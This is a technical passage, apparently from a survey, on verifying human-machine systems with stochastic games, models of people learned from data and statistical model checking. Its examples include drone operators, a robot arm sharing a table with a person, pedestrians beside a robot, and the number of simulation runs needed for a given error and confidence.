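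For the same four states, the result depends on how the analyst models the operator. If the operator tosses a fair coin between the two roads, the model is an MDP and the drone gets home with probability 0.8. If the analyst leaves the operator's choice open in an MDP, the optimiser always picks the coast road and the probability is 1. Of the three probabilities, only the 0.7 holds whatever the operator does.

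For a cost such as time or fuel, the roles swap, so the machine tries to minimise the expected total while the person tries to maximise it. The value at each step is the cost of that step plus the expected value of what follows. Kwiatkowska and colleagues follow the common convention of assigning infinite cost to any path that never reaches the goal.

The values in real games seldom settle in three rounds, so the program needs a rule for stopping. Kwiatkowska and colleagues stop when the largest relative change between two rounds is small enough. They describe this rule as simple but common, and more sophisticated ones exist. A small change does not prove that the values are close to their limit, because they may still be rising slowly. Searching the game's graph beforehand helps, since it finds the states whose value is exactly 0, exactly 1 or infinite without iteration.

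Most of the work in this section uses one program, PRISM-games. Šimaitis (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, explains the gap it filled. Existing tools for probabilistic models could not represent several components that each make decisions, and tools that could represent such competition had no probabilities. PRISM-games extends the model checker PRISM to cover both. For the drone at the junction, the analyst would type a query equivalent to

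⟨⟨machine⟩⟩ Pmax=? [F base]

For this query, the program computes the highest probability the machine can guarantee of eventually reaching the base, whatever the other players do. It can also return the strategy that achieves this probability.

### A drone operator with known habits

Feng and colleagues modelled a surveillance drone that photographs targets along a network of roads, first as an MDP and then as a game. In practice, at least two people operate such a drone, one to fly it and one to steer the camera. In their scenario, the automation does most of the flying, and a single operator steers the camera, decides when a picture is good enough, and chooses the next road at three of the six waypoints (the checkpoints w2, w5 and w6).

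The drone's 63 states are the six waypoints, eight angles of approach to each, and nine points along the roads. Some roads pass through restricted operating zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone.

The operator's part is a Markov chain with a counter k for the number of camera tasks completed so far. Each task goes as follows:

1. The counter goes up by one, unless it has already reached the fatigue threshold T.
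2. The workload is low or high, with probability 0.5 each.
3. The picture is good with probability pₗ(k) under low workload and pₕ(k) under high workload, where pₕ(k) is never the larger of the two.
4. After a bad picture, the drone loiters at the waypoint and the operator tries again. After a good one, it flies on.

Fatigue enters through the accuracy. Below the threshold, the two probabilities keep their initial values. At the threshold, the model multiplies both by a discount factor f. With the settings that Feng and colleagues use most often, which are initial accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, a threshold of 10 tasks and a discount of 0.7, the arithmetic is:

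| Operator | Good picture, low workload | Good picture, high workload | Average | Mean number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| Tired | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.595 | 1.68 |

The form of this model follows published research. Feng and colleagues cite evidence that errors increase with stress and decrease with proficiency, and a vigilance study in which response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70 to 80 per cent of their starting value. They had no data on real operators, and chose "fictional numbers" for the parameters to agree with these general trends. The mission times and zone visits below therefore demonstrate the method and do not measure any operator's performance.

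The two parts run in parallel and synchronize on every "loiter" and "fly" action. The operator's part contains only probabilities, so only the drone makes decisions, and an optimal strategy for the combined MDP, which has about 60,000 states, is a flight plan.

That flight plan depends on who is on duty. In one mission the drone starts at w1 and has to visit w2 and w6 on as little fuel as possible, at one unit for each hop between neighbouring points. A cautious operator always avoids the restricted zones, choosing road point r5 at w2 and r2 at w6. The best plan for this operator is

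w1 → r1 → r2 → w6 → r2 → r1 → w1 → r9 → w2

and costs 8 units. A second operator tends to enter the zones, perhaps for lack of training, and chooses r7 at w2 and r3 at w6. For this one the best plan is

w1 → r9 → w2 → r7 → r8 → w6

and costs 5 units, but r8 lies in a restricted zone. The automation visits the waypoints in opposite orders because it can predict what each operator will do at the first checkpoint. With the second operator it also takes advantage of a bad habit. Nothing in the objective counts against entering the zone, so the optimal plan sends the drone to the very checkpoint at which this operator will choose the dangerous road.

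The remedy is to minimize zone visits as well as completion time. Feng and colleagues did this for the expected values of both quantities, using the same three waypoints. Each loiter takes 10 time units and each flight between neighbouring points takes 60. No single plan is best for both quantities, so the result is a Pareto curve, the set of combinations in which neither quantity can improve unless the other gets worse. With initial accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, the fastest plan takes about 400 time units with 0.75 expected zone visits, and avoiding the zones altogether takes at least 1,040. The 0.75 is an average, so a single mission may involve several visits or none. An operator can pick a point on the curve, and the program produces the plan that achieves it.

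Feng and colleagues also varied the operator's characteristics, which shifted the curve. Lower accuracy made missions longer. Fatigue had a weaker effect, probably because it adds little time. In the table, a tired operator needs about half an attempt more per waypoint, or 5 time units, while a single hop takes 60. The probabilities with which the operator chooses roads at the checkpoints had by far the largest effect, and also the least regular.

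### An operator who may do anything

Those road choices are also the hardest part of the operator model to specify. Training logs may show how often an operator took the bridge, but operators sometimes intervene because something unplanned has happened. In their second model, Feng and colleagues therefore assign no probabilities to the operator's choice of road or to the angle at which the drone approaches a waypoint. They treat these choices as the second player's moves in a stochastic game, but still model the camera work probabilistically.

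The game models the operator as an opponent, without implying hostility, because a plan that works against an opponent works with anybody. But an operator with complete control of the route can make every plan fail. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the operator sends the drone around w2, w6 and w5 forever, so it never covers all the waypoints.

A delegation probability rules this out. At each checkpoint, the operator leaves the choice of road to the automation with this probability and otherwise chooses freely. This is a weaker assumption than a full set of road probabilities, and the delegation probability does not depend on the map, so a team could measure it in training and use it elsewhere. It also limits how long an obstructive operator can delay the mission. At w6, for example, a single delegated choice lets the drone take r8 towards w2 and finish the three-waypoint mission.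 The average number of choices up to and including the first delegated one is 1 divided by the delegation probability, which is 2.5 at a probability of 0.4 and 10 at a probability of 0.1. For delegation probabilities between 0.4 and 1, the worst-case expected time in the study lies between 300 and 500 time units and falls as the operator delegates more.

Feng and colleagues report an expected time of around 3,500 time units with no delegation. A longer time makes sense, since the operator now makes every checkpoint decision and the plan has to allow for the worst one each time. But a finite number is puzzling, because the worst-case expected time should be infinite if an uncooperative operator can prevent completion.

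Part of the explanation may be that the two statements refer to different missions. The endless loop stops the drone from covering all six waypoints. The 3,500 seems to belong to the shorter mission, because Feng and colleagues compare it with the trade-off curves for w1, w2 and w6. A drone that flies round w2, w6 and w5 completes that mission on its first lap. But the operator also has a shorter loop. If the drone goes to w6 first, the operator can send it along r3 to w5, which is also a checkpoint, and straight back to w6, again and again. The published rules do not forbid turning back, and the cautious operator's 8-unit route turns back at w6. Going to w2 first would not obviously help, because the loop in the example implies a road between w5 and w2 as well.

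The way the program scores unfinished missions does not resolve the inconsistency either. Šimaitis gives three versions of the expected-cost query, which differ in how they treat paths that never reach the goal. But an operator who can repeat a loop any number of times before leaving it can push the expected time above any limit, even if every mission eventually ends. Another inconsistency is that the study labels a trade-off curve for zero delegation on a time axis that ends at 1,200, although no point on such a curve can be faster than the minimum expected time.

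Feng and colleagues do not explain the figure. The model may have restricted the operator in a way that the published description omits, or the computation may have stopped before it converged. Readers can reasonably conclude that less delegation means longer worst-case missions, but not that 3,500 time units is a bound on how long a real operator could delay the drone.

### Between one distribution and the worst case

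The MDP requires the analyst to know exactly how often the operator takes each road, whereas the game requires only the delegation probability. Feng and colleagues propose a middle course called an admissible operating region, which is the set of probability distributions that the analyst allows for the operator's choice.

When an operator at a checkpoint chooses among three roads, X, Y and Z, the probabilities of the three choices correspond to a point in a triangle whose corners mean "always X", "always Y" and "always Z". The MDP uses a single point, and the unrestricted game uses the whole triangle. An admissible operating region can be a smaller triangle inside it, with corners that come from observed operators.

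Suppose the mission takes another 300 time units after X, 400 after Y and 1,000 after Z, and that records of three operators give these distributions:

| Operator | X | Y | Z | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 390 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 470 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 420 |

Averaging the three operators' distributions gives a predicted time of about 427 units, which is too optimistic when the second operator is on duty. If any distribution is allowed, the worst case is 1,000, but within the small triangle it is 470. The worst case in the triangle occurs at a corner because the expected time is a weighted average of the three road times, so any mixture of the operators gives a time between theirs.

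The region also shows where better data would be worth collecting. Feng and colleagues suggest solving the game, finding the corner that limits performance, studying how operators behave at that checkpoint, and then solving the game again with the new corner. In the example, that means observing the second operator. If the 0.2 for road Z came from a handful of unusual shifts, the worst case may drop. If the figure is accurate, no better plan is available without retraining the operator or changing the map.

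A larger region gives a more robust plan but usually a slower one. The guarantee holds only while the operator's choices stay inside the region, though they can shift anywhere within it during the mission. Feng and colleagues also mention writing the assumption about the operator into the specification instead of the model. The journal version, *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2016), uses the same combination of MDPs and games.

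### A robot arm and a person at one table

Unlike the drone's operator, who mostly gives instructions, a person working beside a robot arm can reach in and move the objects. Muvvala, Wells and colleagues (2024) apply games to this setting in *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains*. In one task, the robot must build an arch from two supporting blocks with a blue block on top, while a person may pick up or move any of the blocks and the robot's grasp fails 10 per cent of the time.

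Some earlier work on such tasks modeled the person as a pure adversary. These models have no probabilities, so they cannot represent a grasp that usually works or a person who is more likely to reach for one place than another. An adversary could also undo every move the robot makes, so the models limit how many times the person may interfere. Muvvala and colleagues point out that this is odd. With a limit of 30, the robot acts after the thirtieth interruption as though there will never be another, although 30 interruptions are arguably a good reason to expect one.

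In purely probabilistic models, the person's moves are random draws that depend on the current state. They can represent clumsiness and habit, but not someone who pursues a goal and adapts to the robot's actions.

A stochastic game can include both, and Muvvala and colleagues use this to replace the fixed limit in two ways. The first is a ratio, such as one human action for each robot action, with counters that reset at every change of turn so that nobody can save up moves. At a ratio of one to one, the person can still undo everything, and the robot cannot guarantee that it will finish. The second is a 5 per cent chance, at every state, that the person stops intervening for good. The person then stops after 20 opportunities on average, but there is a 21 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 30) that interference continues beyond the thirtieth. This rule is less strict than a fixed limit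 and the robot can win under it, but the guarantee still depends on the assumption that the person eventually leaves the robot alone.

People and robots do not really take turns. To get a turn-based game, Muvvala and colleagues assume that nobody can interrupt the gripper while it opens or closes, and that the person has priority at all other times. They also assume that a person holding a block will eventually put it back. Whether the task is complete can depend on both players. For example, a robot has not finished tidying a room while somebody is reaching for an object.

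Their physical demonstration was noughts and crosses with unsteady hands. Both players choose a cell, but the marker may land in a neighbouring one, with an error whose standard deviation is the width of a cell. An ordinary game solver has no place for the slips, and an MDP has no place for an opponent who is trying to win. Muvvala and colleagues gave the robot two different objectives:

- When it maximised its own chance of winning, it started in the middle and later played near crowded cells, where its marker had fewer wrong places to land.
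- When it minimised the person's chance of winning, it also started in the middle, but then tried to leave empty cells around the person's best move, so that the person was more likely to miss.

Nobody programmed either tactic. In the second, the robot makes its partner's mistakes more likely because the specification rewards it for them. This is clever in a board game but would be undesirable in a robot that shares a workbench with a person. Muvvala and colleagues describe how the robot played but give no win rates, so the demonstration shows that the method can produce such strategies, not that they work well against real players.

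### Larger games and faster algorithms

Muvvala and colleagues sped up their method by changing how the model is built, rather than by improving value iteration. They found that PRISM-games spent most of its time on building the model. The program normally reads a description in its own modelling language and builds a compact symbolic representation, which works well when the model has a regular, layered structure. A table with movable blocks produces a flat list of states with little regularity to exploit. The researchers therefore wrote a script that generates the states, the transition probabilities and the owner of each state directly, and changed PRISM-games to import them. The new approach built models about a hundred times faster and handled problems larger than three objects and eight locations, where the original failed.

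The hundredfold gain is in the time it takes to build a model, and it does not mean that the robot can handle a hundred times as many objects. The results for five objects, with one human action per robot action, show how quickly the games still grow:

| Locations | States | Building the model | Finding the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 43,416 | 1.1 s | 7.4 s |
| 7 | 217,600 | 4.4 s | 38.8 s |
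| 8 | 787,500 | 5.9 s | 60.9 s |
| 9 | 2,304,288 | 90.3 s | 677.6 s |

With ten locations, the script ran out of memory. In most cases, solving the game now takes longer than building it. Kwiatkowska and colleagues instead improved PRISM-games with a symbolic method for games with regular structure. On their benchmarks, it built models faster, sometimes solved them faster, and could store the resulting strategies more compactly. Which approach is better depends on the model's structure, and Muvvala and colleagues still see symbolic methods as the way to handle more objects.

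Computer scientists have long asked whether any algorithm can solve all such games efficiently. According to *Faster Algorithm for Turn-based Stochastic Games with Bounded Treewidth*, by Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues, every deterministic algorithm known before 2026 needed exponential time in the worst case, and nobody knew whether a polynomial-time one exists. Value iteration can take exponential time because each round may bring its estimates only a tiny fraction closer to their limit.

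Soleymani and Farina proved in October 2026 that these games can be solved exactly in quasipolynomial time (*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*). Their algorithm searches for the set of values that another round of updating would leave unchanged. It starts with a box that must contain those values, with one dimension for each unknown, and determines which face it can safely move inwards in each dimension. Each step shortens every side by an eighth, so the number of steps stays small even when value iteration would be very slow.

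OpenAI released its own quasipolynomial algorithms for several types of game at the same time. One covers games in which the players care about their average reward per step, which include games about reaching a goal as a special case. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) states that its running time is at most 2 to the power of a constant times (log L)², where L is the length of the input. For an input of a million bits, and ignoring the constant, the exponent is about 400, compared with a million for a fully exponential algorithm. The improvement is huge in theory, but no computer could run 2⁴⁰⁰ steps. The bound is therefore no reason for an engineer with a game of two million states to abandon value iteration, which often runs much faster than its worst case.

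Lu and colleagues followed in November with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time when the number of chance positions is fixed. The exponent grows in proportion to 2 to the power of that number, so ten chance positions contribute a factor of 1,024 to the exponent. Games that involve people tend to have far more than ten, because every camera task, uncertain grasp and delegated decision adds some. No polynomial algorithm is known for the general case.

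Solvers normally produce a single strategy, which is awkward if new information about the person arrives while the system is running. Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games*, instead compute a certificate that describes a large set of winning strategies through conditions on the choices at each state. The machine can switch between the permitted actions at runtime and keep its guaranteed probability of success, without solving the game again.

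The certificates guarantee that the system stays inside a safe region with at least the required probability and that, as long as it stays there, it meets its objective with probability 1. The objective can be never-ending. For example, a factory robot may have to keep returning to service the machines but enter a radiation area only finitely often. PRISM-games does not support such objectives in general, so Baier and colleagues built their prototype by linking it with three other tools.

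## Verifying against human models learned from data

Feng and colleagues had to invent the numbers that described their drone operator. With recordings of people, an analyst can estimate such numbers instead and verify the resulting model before deployment with the same tools. *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans* (2018), by Junges, Jansen and colleagues, does this for a robot that shares a pavement with a pedestrian.

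### From recorded walks to scores

The pedestrian's goals are to follow the path, avoid obstacles and collect litter. A recording shows where somebody went, but not how much each goal mattered to them. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates this by searching for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely.

*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) fits a model to the movements of twenty-five students who wore headsets and walked through a virtual room of 8.5 by 7.3 metres, with a path, red cubes to avoid and blue spheres to collect. The instructions were to follow the path only, or also to avoid the cubes, collect the spheres, or both. In the model, each goal has a reward r and a discount factor γ, and an object at distance d adds r × γᵈ to the value of a step. With all three goals, the average γ was 0.679 for obstacles and 0.936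 for the path, so at a distance of five units an obstacle keeps 14 per cent of its weight and the path 72 per cent. On walks left out of the fitting, the model's direction differed from the person's by 18 to 28 degrees on average, compared with 51 to 60 degrees for a standard method that does not separate the goals.

Junges and colleagues use an older version of this approach. Their walker stands on a grid, faces one of eight directions, and can step left, straight ahead or right. Each goal has a lookup table, produced by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), with a score for each step according to the angle and distance of the nearest relevant object. Inverse reinforcement learning supplies a weight for each goal, and the weighted scores are added up. An example with real table entries appears in an earlier version of the study, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016), *Probabilistic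 Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*:

| Goal | Weight | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the obstacle | 0.414 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.32 |
| Collect the litter | 0.215 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Follow the path | 0.369 | 0 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.538 | 0.659 | 0.298 |

The tables and weights come from work by Constantin Rothkopf and Dana Ballard. According to Zhang and colleagues, the pair demonstrated their method on a simulated walker. Junges and colleagues also thank two of Zhang's co-authors for data, so it is unclear how much of this walker's behaviour comes from real people.

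### From scores to probabilities

A model checker needs probabilities, and the softmax function turns scores into them. It divides each score by a number τ, called the temperature, raises e to the result, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P(step i) = e^(score of i / τ) ÷ Σ e^(score of j / τ)

For the scores above, two of the temperatures that Junges and colleagues tried give very different walkers:

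| Step | Score | e^(score/0.5) | Probability at τ = 0.5 | e^(score/0.05) | Probability at τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.538 | 2.93 | 35% | 47,100 | 8% |
| Straight | 0.659 | 3.74 | 44% | 529,700 | 92% |
| Right | 0.298 | 1.81 | 21% | 388 | 0.07% |

At a low temperature, the walker nearly always takes the step with the highest score, while at a high temperature the scores hardly affect its choice. Raising the temperature increases the chance of a step to the right from about 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 5, which is crucial if the robot is standing there. Junges and colleagues treat the temperature as a setting to vary, so the analyst still chooses one influential parameter of their learned model.

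### Leaving open what the data do not settle

The learning method assumes that people react only to the nearest object of each type. On a grid, two obstacles are often equally near, as in the example. If the walker reacts to the other obstacle, the scores become 0.533, 0.937 and 0.430. At a temperature of 0.05, the chance of stepping left then falls from 8 per cent to 0.03 per cent.

Nothing in the model indicates which obstacle the walker has in mind. Junges and colleagues therefore make it a nondeterministic choice with one action per obstacle, which turns the walker into an MDP. Assigning probabilities to the obstacles instead would add an assumption for which there is no evidence. The model checker computes the lowest and highest probability of an outcome over all ways of making these choices, and a wide gap between the two means that the missing information matters. In their experiments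 the gap was significant at low temperatures and shrank at higher ones. The example behaves the same way, since at a temperature of 0.5 changing the obstacle only lowers the probability of a left step from 35 to 25 per cent.

Nondeterminism can also represent missing data. If a situation never occurs in the recordings, the model can include several possible sets of scores for it, and the checker analyzes them all. Junges and colleagues describe this use, but their case study applies nondeterminism only to ties. The 2016 version leaves table entries with little supporting data to a future extension, so a score based on a handful of observations counts as much as one based on thousands.

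Another option is to give each probability a range. For *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (2014), Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues recorded people in a driving simulator, sometimes while they answered calls or texts. From these recordings they estimated how often a driver would keep to the lane, change lanes or drift off the road in the next 1.2 seconds. They turned each measured frequency p into a range from c × p to (2 − c) × p, where c is the analyst's confidence in the data. With c = 0.95, a frequency of 20 per cent becomes a range of 19 to 21 per cent. The checker then assumes the worst values the ranges allow.

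This rule fails for behaviour that never occurred in the recordings. Such behaviour has a frequency of zero, so its probability range is zero to zero and the proof excludes it. Sadigh and colleagues also used a second rule based on counts. Its ranges narrow as observations accumulate, but they still allow some probability for a listed outcome not yet observed.

Probability ranges that start at zero make verification harder because the event may be rare or impossible. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) show in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* that checking long-run requirements with such ranges is much like solving a game. When the ranges come from sampled data, the guarantees are also probabilistic, since a sample can be misleading.

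### Adding the robot

The robot can turn 90 degrees on the spot or move forward, and it takes turns with the walker. Together they form a stochastic game in which one player controls the robot and the other resolves the walker's nondeterministic choices. On an 11×11 grid with two obstacles, two pieces of litter and three waypoints, the walker's model has about 94,000 states, but the game has 74 million.

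Neither the symbolic nor the explicit (state-by-state) version of PRISM-games worked well here:

| Game | States | Symbolic: build, then solve | Explicit: build, then solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 grids | 2.5 to 16 million | under 30 s, then 4.5 to 80 min | 40 min to 20 h, then 5 to 35 min |
| 11×11 grid, seven objects | 74 million | under 30 s, then 70 h | up to 200 h, then not reported |

Only the explicit version could output the robot's strategy. The largest game had 3.1 billion states, and Junges and colleagues give no solving time for it. Learned data are part of the difficulty, because the softmax produces a different probability in almost every situation, leaving little regularity to compress. The input files ran to 100,000 lines, compared with at most about 1,000 for typical examples.

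To study the trade-off between speed and safety, Junges and colleagues used an 8×8 grid with seven objects. The robot had to reach the other side without being in the same cell as the walker at any point. One strategy had a 92 per cent probability of success within 10 steps and 93 per cent within 30. For a slower strategy, the probabilities were 90 and 99 per cent. Failures include running out of time, so the probability of a collision on the way within 30 steps is at most 7 per cent for the first strategy and 1 per cent for the second.

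To make the computation manageable, Junges and colleagues turned the game into an MDP by breaking every tie with a fixed rule, which picks the obstacle closest to straight ahead and then prefers left to right. They computed those percentages on the MDP, so the 99 per cent holds only for a walker who follows the rule.

### Checking the walker alone

Model checking a learned human model before adding the robot can reveal errors that are hard to spot in a table of scores. On a 20×20 grid, when the walker's only goal was to follow the waypoints, most runs took more than 30 steps. The walker weaved because it earned a reward for each waypoint and had no penalty for going in circles. In many cases it also had a substantial chance of walking off the grid, because the score tables contained no information about edges.

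Junges and colleagues also mention "unexpected outliers" in the tables without identifying them. The fragment they published in 2016 contains a likely one. When an obstacle is straight ahead and two to three cells away, going straight scores −1.12 and turning right −0.04, so the walker turns. When the obstacle is at most one cell away, going straight scores −0.40 and either turn about −0.87, so the walker prefers to walk into it, judging only by the goal of avoiding obstacles.

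A good statistical fit does not rule out such behaviour. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) fitted models of drivers to recordings from German motorways, to use in training robots. They compared each model's speeds, accelerations and gaps with the real ones. A simple neural network matched the recordings best on average, but its cars crashed in 63 per cent of simulated runs. Even a model whose cars accelerated at random matched the recordings better than three traditional rule-based models did, but its cars crashed in 91 per cent of runs, compared with at most 0.06 per cent for the rule-based models.

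This can happen because the comparison treats each feature separately. A simulated car can brake as often and as hard as a real one but at the wrong moments. In verification, the neural network would produce collisions that no controller could prevent. The rule-based models, by contrast, may leave out mistakes that real drivers make.

### Measuring how well operators detect an attack

Elfar, Zhu and colleagues collected data on whether an operator can tell that a drone's reported position is wrong (*Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, 2019). An attacker who falsifies satellite navigation signals can push a drone off course in steps too small for automatic detection. The operator can catch this by comparing the drone's camera image with the map.

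In a simulator, 36 participants made 641 such comparisons:

| What participants compared | Share of attempts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

The overall error rate is about 17 per cent. But a single rate is little use for planning a route, because a distinctive road junction is easier to recognise than a field. Elfar and colleagues therefore ran a survey in which people rated, on a five-point scale, how similar pairs of locations looked. They trained a predictor on the ratings, using the features that participants had relied on in the simulator.

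The predictor gives a similarity between 0 and 1 for any two places on the map. The game uses this number as the probability that the operator answers correctly when the camera and the map show the same place, and 1 minus the number when they show different places. For example, if two different places have a similarity of 0.3, the game gives the operator a 70 per cent chance of noticing the attack. A similarity rating does not measure how often operators answer correctly, and Elfar and colleagues do not report checking the resulting probabilities against the 641 attempts.

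In the game, the drone and the operator play against the attacker. The drone cannot see the attacker's moves, so it cannot follow a strategy that depends on them. Elfar and colleagues therefore reorder the game so that the drone commits to a series of moves, the attacker chooses a deviation for each one, and the operator checks the location only after that. The synthesised strategy specifies a route and when to ask for a check, while keeping the drone out of hazard zones.

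On a 10×10 map, the longer the drone waited before asking for a check, the lower the probability of a correct check that the strategy could guarantee. Against the worst attack, the drone needed more than four checks to have any guaranteed chance of reaching its target. Planning eight moves ahead required a model with nearly 2.2 million states, which took about an hour and a half to build. The model for three moves had 948 states and took under three seconds.

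The model leaves out the operator's skill and workload, although the simulator missions included both high and low workloads. It also assumes that repeating a check does not change the chance of success. If errors are independent, an operator who is wrong 15 per cent of the time will get three checks in a row wrong about once in 300 times. But an operator who misreads a junction once may misread it on every check. Time pressure also mattered in a later evaluation. People with enough time judged places on the safer route harder to confuse with the target, but a group with a tight time limit showed no significant preference and said they did not have time to look at both pictures.

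### Learning an automaton from a simulated driver

Recordings may contain few or no dangerous situations, and researchers cannot have a driver repeat the same near-collision a thousand times. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, therefore query a simulated driver. They use ACT-R, a cognitive architecture (a general program for simulating perception, memory and decisions) that typically runs in cycles of 50 milliseconds. The simulated driver follows another car on a single-lane road and chooses an acceleration based on the headway, the time needed to cover the gap at the current speed.

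ACT-R is too complicated for a game solver, so the researchers extract a small automaton from it with Dana Angluin's L* algorithm. L* feeds the driver sequences of headway readings, which here have four possible levels, and records the responses. Part of the record looks like this, with the chosen acceleration in each cell:

| Readings so far | If the next reading is 1 | If the next reading is 2 |
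|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 |

The rows differ, so the two histories must lead to different states of the automaton. Histories whose responses match for every continuation tried become a single state. Once the record is consistent, the algorithm builds an automaton and compares it with ACT-R on random sequences. It adds any disagreement to the record and repeats the process. The final automaton had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and headway level.

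Hajnorouzi and colleagues then combined the automaton with models of the two cars, sensor errors and a controller, and solved the game with the model checker UPPAAL. The following car had to never overtake the leader before it reached its destination. The controller can accept the driver's acceleration, give a hint that makes the driver look again, or override the driver and brake. UPPAAL found a winning strategy.

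That strategy is guaranteed to work only against the automaton, so the framework includes a test against the full ACT-R driver:

1. Run the controller with the full driver model and monitor the requirement.
2. If a violation occurs, use the trace as a counterexample to refine the automaton.
3. Solve the game again with the new automaton, and repeat.

If no winning strategy exists, the designer can refine the automaton or give the controller more powerful actions, such as braking instead of only warning. Hajnorouzi and colleagues have not proved that the refinement loop converges, and they have not yet applied it in the case study.

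The evidence that the controller behaves as intended is a set of simulation traces. In the first mode the car should use the driver's acceleration, but the published excerpt, as printed, does not confirm this. In one row the driver chooses −2 and the car applies 1, and in another the driver chooses 0 and the car again applies 1. The columns may record slightly different moments, which could explain the mismatch.

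The automaton is also deterministic, so the same readings always produce the same response. Sensor errors vary the readings, but the game includes no slower or more impatient driver. Junges and colleagues' walker, despite its oddities, has more freedom. Hajnorouzi and colleagues suggest probabilistic or nondeterministic learning to cover differences between people, and acknowledge that tests with real drivers are still necessary.

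### What stays fixed

Learned models of people are most reliable for things people do often. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, each walk gave about 100 data points, so four walks under one instruction gave about 400 per person. A movement that somebody makes once in 1,000 steps has a 67 per cent chance of never appearing in those 400 points. The softmax still assigns it a probability, but that number comes from the formula and the temperature. Four walks are also too few to distinguish a collision risk of 0.05 per cent per step from one of 0.1 per cent, although over 30 steps the first adds up to 1.5 per cent and the second to 3 per cent.

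There is better evidence that learned goals carry over to new surroundings. Zhang and colleagues combined the rewards from the avoiding task and the collecting task, and the result closely matched the rewards they estimated directly when people did both (0.415 combined and 0.422 direct for obstacles). But the rewards changed with the instructions and differed clearly between individuals, so a model fitted to one person or task may not suit another.

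The machine may change how people behave. Junges and colleagues had no suitable data on how pedestrians react to a moving robot, so they assumed the walker either ignores it or treats it as a stationary obstacle. Engineers can relearn the model from field observations or update it while the system runs, but a proof completed beforehand applies only to the old model. A driver who discovers that the car will brake by itself may start to follow more closely, and the 13-state automaton would still describe the driver's earlier behavior.

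## Statistical model checking of robots that work with people

Modeling a robot that guides a hospital patient to a doctor's office requires more detail than the learned pedestrian model in the previous section, in which the pedestrian moves between grid cells and never tires. The patient tires while walking and recovers while resting, the robot speeds up and brakes, its battery drains, and the distance between the two keeps changing. These quantities are continuous and affect one another. If the patient needs to rest, for example, the robot has to wait, and the trip may run past its deadline.

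Rounding continuous quantities to fixed steps makes an exhaustive search possible in principle, but there can be too many combinations to check. With 1,000 possible distances, 50 speeds, 100 battery levels and 100 fatigue levels, there are 500 million, before the model includes where anyone is in the building. Using the exact equations doesn't solve the problem either, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a system can reach a given state. Statistical model checking simulates the model many times and counts how often the requirement holds, instead of searching exhaustively.

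### Stochastic hybrid automata

A hybrid automaton is a state machine in which each state, called a location, has its own differential equations. An automaton that models a patient might have two locations, Standing and Walking, with one equation for how fatigue falls while the patient stands and another for how it rises while the patient walks. A transition can have a condition, such as "fatigue has reached 0.9", and it can send a signal that makes another automaton take a transition at the same moment, so the robot and the patient can start moving together.

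In a stochastic hybrid automaton, the choice of transition, the wait before it, and the constants in the equations can all be random. For instance, the simulator can draw a new fatigue rate from a normal distribution each time the patient starts walking, to reflect how much people vary.

The checking procedure is simple:

1. Simulate one run up to a time limit, drawing all the random values along the way.
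2. Check whether the requirement held on that run.
3. Repeat, then report the share of successful runs and an interval around it.

The second step needs only a program that can check a specification against a single run. Engineers can therefore use the same kind of specification for runtime monitoring and for statistical model checking at design time, as *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* notes. *AS2FM* (2025) applies statistical model checking to robots that use the ROS 2 software framework, and argues that the method scales better than exhaustive search and finds unusual failures faster than ordinary software testing.

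The drawback is that every choice in the model needs a probability, unlike in a stochastic game, because a simulator cannot sample from "the person may do anything".

### How many runs are enough

Let p be the true probability of success and p̂ the share of successes in N independent runs. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) derives the standard sample size from a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959. The chance that p̂ exceeds p by ε or more is at most e^(−2Nε²), and the same limit applies to errors in the other direction. An analyst who accepts a total error probability of δ allows δ/2 for each direction and solves for N:

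e^(−2Nε²) ≤ δ/2, so N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An error of at most 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence requires 738 runs. Here ε and δ are both 0.05, so ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) = ln 40/0.005 ≈ 737.8, which is rounded up.

The number of runs required does not depend on the size of the model. A model with two locations and a model of a whole hospital ward both need 738 runs, although each run of the larger one takes longer. The number rises steeply as the allowed error ε shrinks, because the formula divides by ε². An error of 0.01 requires 18,445 runs, and an error of 0.001 requires more than 1.8 million.

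Many experiments need fewer runs than the bound, which covers the worst case. The model checker UPPAAL computes a Clopper-Pearson interval from the results so far and stops when the interval is narrow enough. If the first 29 runs all succeed, it reports 0.95 ± 0.05, because a robot with a true success rate of 90 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of completing 29 runs without a failure. Success rates near one half need the most runs, about 400 for the same precision. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) proves that the Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside the one from an earlier method in the verification literature, so it needs fewer runs.

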